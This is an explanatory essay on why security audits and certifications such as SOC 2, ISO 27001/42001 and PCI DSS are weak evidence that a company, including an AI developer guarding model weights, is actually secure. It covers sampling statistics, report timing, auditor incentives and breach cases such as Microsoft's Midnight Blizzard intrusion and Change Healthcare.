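An ISO 42001 certificate is, on its own, very weak evidence that a company has secured its model weights, even though the standard is specifically about AI. The standard concerns how an organisation manages AI risks in general and, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, "does not mandate specific AI controls". Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year, and Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app have one too.

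### Are narrow scopes a bad thing?

Narrow scopes are defensible. Every system in scope adds evidence to gather and tests to run, and reports such as ANS's are already long. A SOC 2 audit also measures controls against promises to customers. A hospital that sends patient notes to an API mostly wants to know who can read them, so covering the training cluster would cost the developer money and give the hospital little useful information.

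A narrow scope can also reflect good engineering. Under PCI DSS, businesses that isolate card data from their other systems can have fewer systems audited. Similarly, a developer that kept model weights on a few isolated machines would be cheaper to audit and harder to steal from. After its May incident, METR moved its public applications into an environment separate from its internal systems.

In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, Zeltser argues that software companies also have an incentive to exclude their weakest processes from the audit. He presents this as a predictable result of letting vendors define the scope, and doesn't claim to have measured how often it happens. Intruders can still enter through an excluded system and move into an audited one. CISA's red team did something similar when it crossed from a federal agency into another organisation's network.

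I think the argument from customer relevance fails for model weights, even if it is right for most software. It depends on the people harmed by a breach being the customers who read the report. If a state steals a model and uses it to attack someone, the victim may never have bought anything from the developer, and customers have little reason to pay for a wider audit on the victim's behalf.

### What a reader can check

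A customer who has the full SOC 2 report can learn a lot from the system description, which is usually easier to read than the control tables. Exclusions may take up a single sentence, as METR's do. It is most useful to list where the important data is, including backups and test copies, and look for each place in the description. If a place is missing, the customer can ask the vendor whether the auditor examined it and request the evidence.

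Carve-outs take more work because the reader also needs the supplier's own report. They have to check that it covers the relevant service and location, and that the supplier's auditor tested the controls assumed in the first report. For example, AWS's auditor should have tested a control that matches METR's assumption about destroying hardware. The reader should also find out who in their own organisation performs each assumed customer control, because neither auditor will have checked that.

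A customer reviewing an ISO 27001 certificate should request the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability with the date shown on the certificate. OpenAI lists a Statement of Applicability among the documents on its portal. Customers of an AI developer should also ask which systems hold copies of the model weights and which of those systems an outside auditor has examined. The developer may decline to answer for good security reasons, but then the customer should not count the certificate as evidence about the weights.

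## What can a small sample say about rare failures?

Auditors rarely check everything in an audit's scope. A company might require a second factor on all 10,000 of its login accounts. The auditor picks 25 accounts, finds a second factor on each, and writes "no exceptions noted" beside the control. This means only that those 25 accounts had a second factor, though a customer could easily take it to mean that every account is protected.

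A small sample can give a reasonable rough estimate of how often a control fails, but it is very likely to miss a rare failure, and an attacker may need only one.

### How auditors plan a sample

Auditors mostly test controls by attribute sampling, in which each item passes or fails. The items come from a population, the whole set the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all 10,000 accounts or every software change in a year. A deviation, or exception, is a tested item for which the control did not work as described. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), the US housing department inspector general's guidance for auditors, requires them to define an exception before testing and check that the population is complete.

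The auditor then chooses a tolerable deviation rate, the highest failure rate they will accept before concluding that the control is ineffective. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US listed companies, a rate of 5% or less is reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more is reasonable when other tests also provide evidence.

A 90% confidence level means that a control that fails more often than the tolerable rate should have at most a 10% chance of passing. A control that passes does not necessarily have a 90% chance of working.

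Finally, the auditor estimates how many deviations to expect, usually none. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed seven large firms in 2023, and its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* reports that most plan their control tests for zero deviations.

These three documents concern audits of financial statements and government programmes, but SOC 2 auditors use the same theory. Linford & Co, a firm that specialises in SOC 2 reports, aligns its sample sizes with the AICPA's sampling guide. For a population of 250 or more, it starts with 25 items if it expects no deviations.

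### What 25 clean items rule out

Suppose a control fails at rate p, and the auditor picks n items at random from a large population. Each item has a 1 − p chance of passing, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the control fails one time in ten, the chance that a sample of 25 contains no failures is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

To find the worst failure rate that a clean sample leaves open, let α be the risk of error that the auditor accepts, which is 10% at 90% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for p gives

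p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 25 and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 8.8% at 90% confidence and 11.3% at 95%. The AICPA's tables, which McGraw Hill reprints, contain the same figures. In a company with 10,000 accounts, 25 clean items are therefore consistent with up to about 880 unprotected accounts at 90% confidence and about 1,130 at 95%. The auditor's best single estimate is still zero, the rate in the sample.

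The same equation gives the smallest clean sample an auditor needs, n = ln α / ln(1 − p), where p is now the tolerable rate. HUD OIG's sampling software gave slightly larger numbers, which HUD OIG then rounded up.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate | Smallest clean sample by the formula | HUD OIG's software | HUD OIG's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 23 | 25 |
| 95% | 10% | 29 | 32 | 35 |
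| 90% | 5% | 45 | 48 | 50 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 64 | 65 |

Other authorities give nearly the same numbers. *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1*, from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists a sample of 45 items with no deviations for 90% confidence and a 5% tolerable deviation rate. PCAOB's example for a 5% rate is 60 items with no deviations.

Sample sizes between about 25 and 65 are common because auditors mostly choose from two confidence levels and two tolerable deviation rates, and expect no deviations. Population size hardly matters once it is large. GAO's figures assume more than 5,000 items, and GAO says a smaller population generally makes little difference unless the sample exceeds a tenth of it. So identical sample sizes across clients are not suspicious in themselves.

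A clean sample of 25 is good evidence against widespread failure. If one account in five lacked a second factor, the auditor would have only a 0.4% chance of finding none of them in the sample. If half the accounts lacked one, the chance would be about three in 100 million. But ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take nearly 3,000 clean items, which is more than anyone checks by hand.

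### Sampling in practice

The formula assumes that the auditor picks items at random. Many auditors also use haphazard selection, which means picking items without any system while trying to avoid bias. Linford & Co lists it among its methods. The FRC found that some audit teams had recorded haphazard selection as random, and warned that haphazard samples carry a greater risk of bias. One of the seven firms did not base its sample sizes for controls on a statistical model, and some of the others initially struggled to explain how they had derived theirs from one.

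An auditor may extend the sample when an item fails. Linford & Co gives the example of a company whose 389 employees must all attend security training. If one of the first 25 employees sampled did not attend, the auditor extends the sample to 40. After a second absence the auditor extends it to 60, and after a third concludes that the control is not operating effectively. This seems fair to the company, since one absence is weak evidence of a general problem, but it makes the test easier to pass. In a large population, a control that fails one time in ten would pass about 12% of the time under this rule, compared with 7% if the auditor stopped at 25 and accepted no failures. GAO generally discourages extending a sample unless the auditor planned for it in advance.

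Controls that run less often get much smaller samples. For a quarterly control, such as a review of access rights, AICPA suggests testing two occurrences, and the FRC's firms had minimums of one to three. If a company skipped one of its four reviews, an auditor who picked two at random would miss the gap half the time.

### Three accounts in ten thousand

Suppose the company has protected all but three of its 10,000 accounts. How likely is the auditor's sample to include at least one of those three?

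There are C(N, n) ways to choose n items from a population of N. If k of the items are exceptions, C(N − k, n) of those choices avoid all of them. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

For three accounts and a sample of 25, this simplifies to

1 − (9,975/10,000) × (9,974/9,999) × (9,973/9,998) ≈ 0.75%.

Each fraction is the chance that one more unprotected account is among the 9,975 the auditor does not sample. The table gives the results for other numbers of accounts.

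| Unprotected accounts out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 25 finds one | Chance that a sample of 65 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 72% | 96% | about 60 |
| 100 (1%) | 22% | 48% | about 290 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2.5% | 6.3% | about 2,600 |
| 3 (0.03%) | 0.75% | 1.9% | about 6,300 |

In the first row, sampling works as designed. In the last row, an auditor would have to test nearly two thirds of the accounts. An auditor who drew a fresh sample of 25 every year would need about 92 years for an even chance of finding one of the three.

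A bigger sample would not entirely solve the problem, because the auditor is measuring a rate. If three of 10,000 accounts lack a second factor, the rate is 0.03%, far below any tolerable rate in the standards. An auditor who found all three and judged by the rate alone would still conclude that the control was effective. Auditors are also supposed to consider the nature and cause of each deviation, and a SOC 2 Type II report lists exceptions for customers to read. But a company could easily receive a favourable opinion despite three missing second factors, as ANS did despite its exceptions.

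An attacker is looking for an unprotected account, however rare such accounts are. By the same formula, 25 random tries would give the attacker the same 0.75% chance of reaching one. But the attacker can keep trying for months and start with accounts that look old or forgotten. The attacker would still need a password, so finding the account doesn't guarantee a break-in.

Auditors can also choose which items to test. Under the PCAOB's standard for checking account balances, they should examine every item for which accepting sampling risk isn't justified and sample only the rest. A security auditor could similarly test every administrator account, which works well when the dangerous accounts are easy to recognize. An auditor can also inspect the central setting that requires a second factor at login, which provides stronger evidence than checking 25 individual accounts. But inspecting the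 setting doesn't help with accounts it doesn't govern, and those may well be the ones an attacker finds.

### Why accountants tolerate failures

Financial auditors have a good reason to accept a 5% failure rate in a control. The PCAOB points out that a payment without the required approval may still be proper, so errors in the accounts are usually rarer than deviations from the control. The errors that do occur are often small compared with the total. An auditor who knows that fewer than 5% of payments lack approval has learned something useful about how wrong the accounts could be.

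Security deviations are also mostly harmless. Most accounts without a second factor probably never lead to a break-in. But the damage isn't proportional to the number of deviations, because one account can give an intruder access to the whole network. Attackers also look for deviations that lead to something valuable, which makes a deviation more likely to result in a loss.

Accountants face some adversaries, such as a dishonest employee who may hide a theft where the controls are weakest. The PCAOB requires auditors who discover an irregularity to consider its wider implications, but a sample of 25 may not reveal one.

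### Microsoft's old test account

Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading its corporate email. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024.

According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group got in by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It succeeded with an account with no second factor in an old test tenant (a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own accounts and settings).

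Midnight Blizzard used a test account to find and take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The group then created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes. It read the email of some senior leaders and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments, initially looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

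In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the Midnight Blizzard hacker group had accessed its source code. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that Microsoft later confirmed the group had accessed its source code and internal systems.

Microsoft said that if the same team set up the test tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that logins required a second factor. This suggests that the company had a sound rule for new systems but had not applied it to all its old ones. After the attack, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even where this would disrupt business processes.

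The intrusion depended on at least two exceptions, the test account and the over-privileged application, because the account would have been much less useful without the application. At a company as large as Microsoft, neither would have noticeably changed a failure rate. An auditor sampling from all its accounts would have been very unlikely to pick the test account, and an auditor focusing on important accounts would have had little reason to check it.

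### The Change Healthcare portal

Change Healthcare processes payments and insurance claims for American doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, bought it in 2022. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that on 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal for remote desktop access, which did not require a second factor. They moved through Change's systems and copied data, and nine days later they encrypted the systems, making them unusable.

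UnitedHealth shut down much of Change's network to contain the attack, which left pharmacies submitting claims by hand and some medical practices struggling to pay their staff. Witty authorised a ransom of $22 million. The company's final count of people affected was about 192.7 million (McKeon, 2025, *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million*). The breach was still the largest on record in healthcare in October 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action*).

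UnitedHealth already required a second login factor across the company. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports Witty's explanation that Change was a 40-year-old company that came with older technology. Change had published articles urging its customers to take security seriously. MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth was still trying to understand, at the time of the hearing, why this server didn't require a second factor.

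Witty also told the Senate that UnitedHealth repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. If an auditor used these attempts as the population and found one successful intrusion, the failure rate would be about 0.0002%. That rate would be excellent for almost any control, but UnitedHealth's customers could have learned nothing useful from it about the February 2024 attack.

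Change Healthcare's *Accreditations & Certifications* describes a yearly SOC 2 Type II audit covering "enterprise infrastructure" and the company's main platform. That description is too general to establish whether the audit covered the portal, so the case can't show that an auditor sampled the company's portals and missed the faulty one.

Both cases also drew attention because they ended in serious intrusions. Many companies must have an unprotected portal or a forgotten test account that no attacker has ever used, and nobody writes reports about those. The two cases show that a single exception can be enough for a very serious intrusion, but they don't show how often an exception leads to one.

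### Testing everything with software

Checking every account avoids the risk of a bad sample. Many companies now keep their accounts and settings in systems that software can read, so a program can connect to the login system, list every account and report those without a second factor. It would find all three unprotected accounts in the example as easily as it would find 500.

Full-population testing removes sampling risk, the chance that the sample differs from the whole, and prevents auditors from choosing convenient items. It also weakens the main argument for sampling. The PCAOB justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining all the data against the harm from a wrong conclusion. When a program can check 10,000 accounts for almost nothing, it's hard to see why an auditor should check 25 and accept the possibility of 880 failures.

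Sampling will probably survive for a while. The FRC's firms expected to keep testing controls extensively even as software took over other audit work. Some said their clients' data wasn't good enough for automated analysis, or they had trouble recruiting people with the right skills. FedRAMP also allows some sampling. Much of what a SOC 2 auditor tests, such as whether managers review access rights with any care, is not a setting that software can read.

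Software also repeats any mistake in the rule it applies. If the rule exempts service accounts, as it did for the backup program in the earlier example, the check will correctly report no failures under that rule, even if those accounts are unprotected. And a list of three unprotected accounts is useful only if it reaches someone who can fix them and doesn't treat 99.97% as good enough.

The more serious limit is that software can test only what is in the inventory. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that an auditor who confirms every debt in a company's books will not discover a debt that nobody recorded. Under its standard, the auditor looks for unrecorded items by starting from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents, and checking whether they appear in the books.

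A security auditor could check whether every system that appears in the company's cloud bills, or in a scan of its internet addresses, is also in the inventory. This catches many forgotten servers, but it would probably have missed the one through which METR lost the key to its model credits, because a researcher had rented that server personally. Acquired companies are another weak point, since a parent company's software can only check the systems that someone has connected to it. Witty said that UnitedHealth could not verify Change's security practices before buying the company.

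Some attacks would get past a perfect inventory too. A common control locks an account after too many failed logins. Microsoft had blocks of this kind, and Midnight Blizzard avoided triggering them by making only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts. It also sent its traffic through home internet connections shared with legitimate users, so blocking or searching for particular addresses did little good. Even if a program had tested the login block on every Microsoft account and correctly found that it always worked, the group would still have got in. Microsoft eventually found the intrusion by reviewing mailbox activity in its logs, using what it already knew about the group's behavior.

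## How long does a Type I or Type II report stay true?

A SOC 2 Type I report covers one date and a Type II report covers a period, and both end before the customer reads the report and decides to rely on it.

### What each type adds

For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls and looks for evidence that they are in place, but doesn't test whether they keep working. TrustNet's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2 Guide* says a Type I report "does not prove sustained execution". A company that set up its quarterly review of access rights last week could pass before anyone has carried out a review.

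A Type II report adds an opinion on how the controls operated over a period and, according to AICPA, a detailed description of the auditor's tests and their results. The period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. The auditor draws samples from the whole period, so the company has to produce evidence from months when no auditor was present.

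A Type II report is stronger evidence than a Type I, mainly because it is much easier to prepare for one date than to keep a control going for a year. A Type II report also lists the auditor's tests, so readers can disagree with the auditor. A customer may see that the auditor looked at only two access reviews, or that the one exception involved an administrator's account, and decide that this matters more than the auditor thought. A Type I report is still useful in some cases, for example after a merger that changed most of a company's controls. Wolf & Company advises readers of a Type I report to ask why the company chose that type and whether a Type II will follow.

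Another audit firm's guide, KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, gives Type I "no ongoing validity" and calls Type II valid for the audit period. That period ends before the report comes out, so under a literal reading every Type II report is invalid by the time anyone reads it. This is too strict, because a control that worked for 12 months will usually work in the thirteenth. But the report becomes weaker evidence as the company changes. AICPA lists new services, new technologies, and changes in operations, processing volume, key staff and legal duties as sources of risk. A fast-growing company can go through all of these in a few months.

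### A timeline of one report

Grant Thornton's *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* gives the example of a Type II report for the year to 30 September 2025, followed by a letter from management covering the next three months. The timeline below uses those dates and adds an audit, a configuration change and an intrusion, all invented.

| Date | Event | Time since the last day that an auditor tested |
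|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025 | Observation period | None |
| October and November 2025 | Fieldwork, in which the auditor tests samples from the observation period | Up to 2 months |
| 20 October 2025 | During a migration, an engineer switches off the second login factor for contractors and forgets to restore it | 20 days |
| 1 December 2025 | The auditor issues a favourable report | 2 months |
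| 5 January 2026 | An executive signs a letter covering October to December; a new customer reads the report and the letter, and signs a contract | 3 months |
| 14 February 2026 | An intruder logs in with a contractor's stolen password | 4½ months |
| 30 September 2026 | The next observation period ends | 12 months |
| 1 December 2026 | The auditor issues the next report | 2 months |

The auditor was examining the company's records on the day the engineer made the change, but those records ended on 30 September. Auditors normally ask management about important events up to the date of the report, but management can't mention a change it doesn't know about. The next auditor may well find the missing second factor, because the change falls within the next observation period. If so, the customer would learn of it more than nine months after the intrusion. Just before the new report comes out,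 the customer is relying on tests of how the controls worked at least 14 months earlier.

The letter covering the months in between is called a bridge, gap or comfort letter. Auditors don't prepare, sign or validate it, according to Grant Thornton. No standard defines it or limits how long it can cover, according to Agency Cybersecurity's *Bridge letter*. By convention it covers up to about three months, and buyers start asking questions as the gap approaches six. In the example, an honest executive could write that nothing important had changed and be wrong. The letter still has some value, because it puts management on record and makes it harder for them to conceal a change they know about.

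These letters are especially common in financial auditing, where a customer's accountants need evidence up to the end of the customer's financial year. Linford & Co describes a customer whose supplier's report covers only nine months of that year. Salesforce offers a new letter each quarter for one of its data products, according to its *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter*. It does this only for the product's SOC 1 report, which covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, and not for its SOC 2 report.

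### What a company can time

Companies have some freedom to choose the observation period. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, Zeltser writes that software companies have an incentive to "time observation windows to avoid known-bad periods". According to Agency Cybersecurity, the period has no minimum length as long as the auditor can form an opinion. Suppose a company discovers in March that nobody has been closing the accounts of people who leave. It can fix the problem and start its period on 1 April. If the period lasts three months, the auditor will see only one quarterly access review. A customer can catch some of this by checking for gaps between consecutive reports and asking about unusually short periods.

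A company might also run its controls only when an audit is near. This mostly fails with daily controls in a Type II audit. If staff checked the logs only in the last month of the year, about 23 of 25 randomly chosen days would have no record of a check. It is easier with yearly controls. A company with the audit periods in the timeline could commission one penetration test in October 2024 and the next in September 2026, 23 months apart, and each period would still contain a test.

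Zeltser also warns that controls may "atrophy once the report ships", though he doesn't say how often this happens. Such lapses are harder to hide when a company has back-to-back Type II audits, because every month eventually falls within a period that an auditor samples.

Short failures are easy to miss even without manipulation. Suppose a daily control fails for ten days before someone fixes it. An auditor who samples 25 of the year's 365 days has about a 49% chance of picking none of those ten. If the sample does include one, the auditor must list the exception even if the company has since fixed the control. The accountants' rules for system descriptions also require management to disclose significant changes during the period and security incidents that resulted from ineffective controls. These requirements don't reveal a failure that nobody noticed and the sample missed.

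### Heartland, Target and Hannaford

SOC 2 reports are confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare a report with a later break-in. The public record is better for payment cards, because breached companies and the card industry have argued openly about PCI DSS assessments.

Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest US payments processor according to Electronic Payments International, passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008 and announced a breach on 20 January 2009. In March, Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another breached processor, from its list of compliant service providers. Heartland then passed its next assessment and was due back on the list on 4 May, according to a press release quoted in *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List* (Dissent, 2009).

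The retailer Target was breached even sooner after its assessment. Its chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), told the Senate in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* that the security firm Trustwave certified Target as compliant on 20 September 2013. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press and expert accounts, puts the attackers' first access to Target's network at 12 November, 53 days later. They used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor at least two months before the breach, so the theft may have happened around the time of the assessment.

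The attackers then put malware on Target's cash registers and stole the details of about 40 million cards customers used between 27 November and 18 December. Target's intrusion detection software reportedly raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed the malware that moved the data out, but the security team didn't react.

A third case came up at a March 2009 congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Yvette Clarke, who chaired the hearing, said that the supermarket chain Hannaford received its PCI DSS certification on 28 February 2008, a day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network.

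### "Not compliant at the time of the breach"

The card industry's main reply to such cases was that no breached company had yet been found to be following PCI DSS when the breach happened. According to Computerworld, Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said this. Bob Russo, who ran the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, told the House Committee on Homeland Security the same. He called an assessment a snapshot and said that effective compliance was more like a feature film, with the company compliant in every frame.

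This is a reasonable description of how controls drift between assessments. Vijayan (2015) reports that companies often fall out of compliance just by adding servers or software. *An open letter to Heartland CEO Robert Carr* (2009) quotes the security analyst Rich Mogull, who compared the problem to auditing a bank one day and having someone leave the vault unlocked the next. Russo compared it to a house that passes a fire inspection and burns down three months later, when the smoke detectors have dead batteries. After Russo told Congressman Ben Ray Luján that PCI DSS makes merchants responsible for checks between assessments, Luján objected that somebody ought to check the fire equipment between inspections.

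Drift is a plausible explanation for Heartland, which announced its breach nine months after its assessment, but a less convincing one for Target. The attackers appear to have moved from a less sensitive part of Target's network to the systems that held customers' data, which suggested to Senate staff that Target had failed to isolate those systems properly. A company is unlikely to change its network layout that much in 53 days. More likely, the weakness was there in September, and the assessor either missed it or considered it acceptable. Target said in its filings that it expected investigators to find it noncompliant.

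Hannaford is the hardest case for the industry to explain because the theft began before the company was certified. Compliance may have lapsed between the assessor's tests and the paperwork. Otherwise, either the assessor certified a noncompliant company or Hannaford was being robbed while it was compliant. If the assessor was wrong, so was the certificate on the day Hannaford received it.

The industry's reply therefore defends the standard but weakens the case for relying on the certificate. Even if a company that follows every rule at every moment won't suffer a breach, customers can only see whether it passed its last assessment. Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called the reply a "clever get-out" for Visa for much the same reason.

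Whether any breach could refute the reply depends on how investigators decide that a company was not compliant. If they treat the breach as proof of non-compliance, no breach could count against the standard. *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) describes an inquiry sent to the Council in February 2009, asking whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data. By 25 March, the only response was an automatic acknowledgement.

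If investigators instead look for any unmet requirement, the reply could be refuted in principle but would be very hard to refute in practice. By the Council's count, PCI DSS had over 225 requirements. Suppose a typical company has a 99% chance of meeting each one on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 225 is

0.99²²⁵ ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

Nine in ten companies would then be out of compliance on any given day, whether or not anyone attacked them. Even if compliance gave no protection, there would be about a one in three chance that ten breached companies were all noncompliant. The 99% is invented and the independence is unrealistic, but the calculation shows that evidence is missing. To show that compliance protects companies, investigators would have to search unbreached companies just as thoroughly and find that many more of them were fully compliant.

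Joe Majka, Visa's head of fraud control, made a better version of the claim at the hearing. He said that in every case Visa reviewed, gaps in the breached company's PCI DSS controls were "major contributors to the breach". A single breach in which the thieves used only weaknesses that the standard allowed could refute this.

The Heartland breach is a possible example. The standard let companies send card data unencrypted over private networks, and the chief information officer of Michaels, a craft retailer, testified that the thieves had reportedly exploited this. Russo replied that anyone following the standard "religiously" didn't need that encryption. The thieves still had to get in and install their software, perhaps by exploiting a violation of the standard, so the example doesn't settle the matter, though Visa's forensic reviews might.

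The industry has revised the standard in response to breaches. Russo told the committee that investigators had traced several breaches to insecure wireless networks, and that the Council then changed the standard. *Breach Findings for Large Merchants* (Jones and Chan, 2015), a presentation by two Visa employees, listed changes in a later version that were related to what Visa had learned from breaches. Some only clarified old rules, but one was a new requirement for penetration tests to check that a merchant's card systems are separate from the rest of its network. Until then, a merchant could comply fully with the standard without testing that separation.

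## Who pays the auditor, and what follows from that?

The card industry can make merchants pay for a new kind of test by adding it to PCI DSS. In a SOC 2 audit, the audited company chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it. The customers who rely on the report usually have no part in this.

It makes sense for a company to pay for its own security audit. If a software company has 200 customers, one auditor can do work that all 200 would otherwise repeat, and no single customer wants to pay for an audit that helps the other 199. Companies also pay the auditors of their financial statements. But the company and its customers want slightly different things. The company needs the report to close a sale, so it wants one soon, at a low price and without exceptions, while the customers want to know whether their data is safe.

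### Why the cheaper audit usually wins

Suppose two audit firms bid for the same client. One offers to inspect settings and records in three weeks for $10,000. The other offers the same work for $50,000, plus a team that will spend a month trying to break in and reach customers' records. These prices are invented, but the choice is realistic. Both firms would give their opinion in the same standard wording, and a purchasing department that only asks whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report would accept either. If the team did break in, the client would also have to fix the problem and perhaps explain it to customers.

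The cheaper firm can also reuse its work, because checking whether a login system requires a second factor is much the same at every client. An attempt to break in depends on how each client's systems fit together, so the hundredth attempt costs nearly as much as the first. Price competition therefore favours uniform checks of documents and settings, even if every auditor is honest.

Some incentives do favour careful audits. An accountant who signs a careless report risks losing their licence and reputation, and a careful customer can reject the report. According to Sean Linton, who chairs AICPA's SOC 2 working group, companies that care about security would still rather have no findings, but they see them as a chance to improve their controls.

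### Software vendors as the front door

Many companies now prepare for an audit with compliance software, which connects to their systems and collects evidence for the auditor, so they don't have to send dozens of screenshots. Most of the software vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign a SOC 2 report, so some refer their customers to firms that can.

*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, reports that there are now dozens of vendors in this market and that some promise results within weeks or even hours. Linton said they dominate online searches for SOC 2 services. An audit firm that depends on a vendor for new clients may therefore face a deadline that the vendor promised before any auditor had looked at the system. If the auditor asks for two more months, the client will be unhappy and the vendor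 may send the next client elsewhere.

Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The magazine also warned that rushed or overly automated reports may rely too much on inquiry, the weakest audit procedure.

These critics have a commercial interest, since they work for firms that compete with the cheap ones. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* predicted in 2025 that the audits would keep getting "easier, faster, and cheaper". That needn't make them worse if auditors save time on collecting evidence rather than on thinking about the client.

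### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, raised $32 million in July 2025. Deepdelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of writing auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to audit firms that signed without doing the work. Deepdelver is the pen name of someone who claims to work for one of Delve's customers. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* dates the post to 18 March 2026.

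The accusation rests mainly on a spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, that led to hundreds of clients' reports. Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about endpoint security software in 493, and another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. This is good evidence of a shared template but weaker evidence of fraud, because both sentences seem to come from the system description. The client is responsible for that description and may reasonably start from a template.

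According to Deepdelver, all 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and conclusions, which the auditor is supposed to write. Every report listed four controls as untestable because nothing had happened to trigger them. By these accounts, no client had suffered a security incident, changed its key staff significantly or lost a customer. If each company had an independent 2% chance of losing a customer during its observation period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 0.5%. Deepdelver also found draft reports with the auditor's conclusions filled in before the client had supplied a description of its system.

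Deepdelver's account of buying the service shows how price competition can work. Delve's quote fell from $15,000 to $6,000 once Deepdelver's company mentioned a competitor, and the lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Deepdelver says the company got only an automated vulnerability scan, which Delve said was sufficient. Some of the company's customers never opened the finished report. Others asked for the penetration test results, and the company lost several deals. Deepdelver admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because rewriting them would have taken too long.

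Delve denied the central claim before the post appeared. After its customers received an anonymous email in late December about the leak, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told them that the email made "falsified claims" and that their audit reports were still valid. He said human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. Delve also published an article claiming that no two of its audit reports were the same. According to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), a vendor's blog post that promotes one of Delve's competitors, Delve later defended itself by claiming that it supplied templates and did not generate reports.

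The pre-written conclusions were in drafts, so an auditor might still have replaced them after testing. Deepdelver says the auditors simply signed them. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' test records could settle this.

The start-up programme Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, asked it to leave in early April, according to Captain Compliance. Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits workers for AI projects. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that the plaintiffs accuse Mercor, Delve and another vendor, LiteLLM, of negligently failing to protect workers' and job seekers' data. Neither the filing nor Y Combinator's decision establishes that the reports were fraudulent. A legal commentary on Mondaq in May noted that Delve disputed aspects of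 the claims and that there was no way to tell how common such practices were, though its authors suspected they were not the norm.

### AICPA's rules on ties with vendors

*SOC engagements* (Journal of Accountancy, April 2026) describes deals with software vendors that can threaten an auditor's independence. The vendor may supply a large share of the auditor's clients, sit in on the auditor's discussions with them, or impose a fixed deadline. It may also sell the audit as part of a package and set the fee. The article also warns against contracts that stop the auditor from criticising the vendor or charge the auditor for access to evidence, and against advertising a "100% pass rate".

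Auditors may still accept referrals, but they have to judge how serious the threat to their independence is, put safeguards in place and decline the work if the safeguards aren't enough. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* (2026) advises clients to check their auditor's independence from the vendor too. This is sensible advice, though KPMG has a commercial interest in giving it because it wants to do these audits itself.

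Apart from the vendor's influence, the client has its own interest in a quick and favourable report, and clients still normally pay the auditor.

Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, described the worst cases in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). In these cases, vendors allegedly promise favourable opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which accountants sign without doing any work. She also said that most companies hire credible firms, but gave no figures.

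### How peer review works

The AICPA's main check on these firms is peer review, in which outside accountants examine a selection of a firm's work, normally every three years. If an audit departs materially from professional standards, the reviewers call it "nonconforming". A nonconforming audit makes it more likely that the firm's review report will record a deficiency and that the firm will have to take follow-up action, such as changing how it manages quality or paying an outsider to review completed audits.

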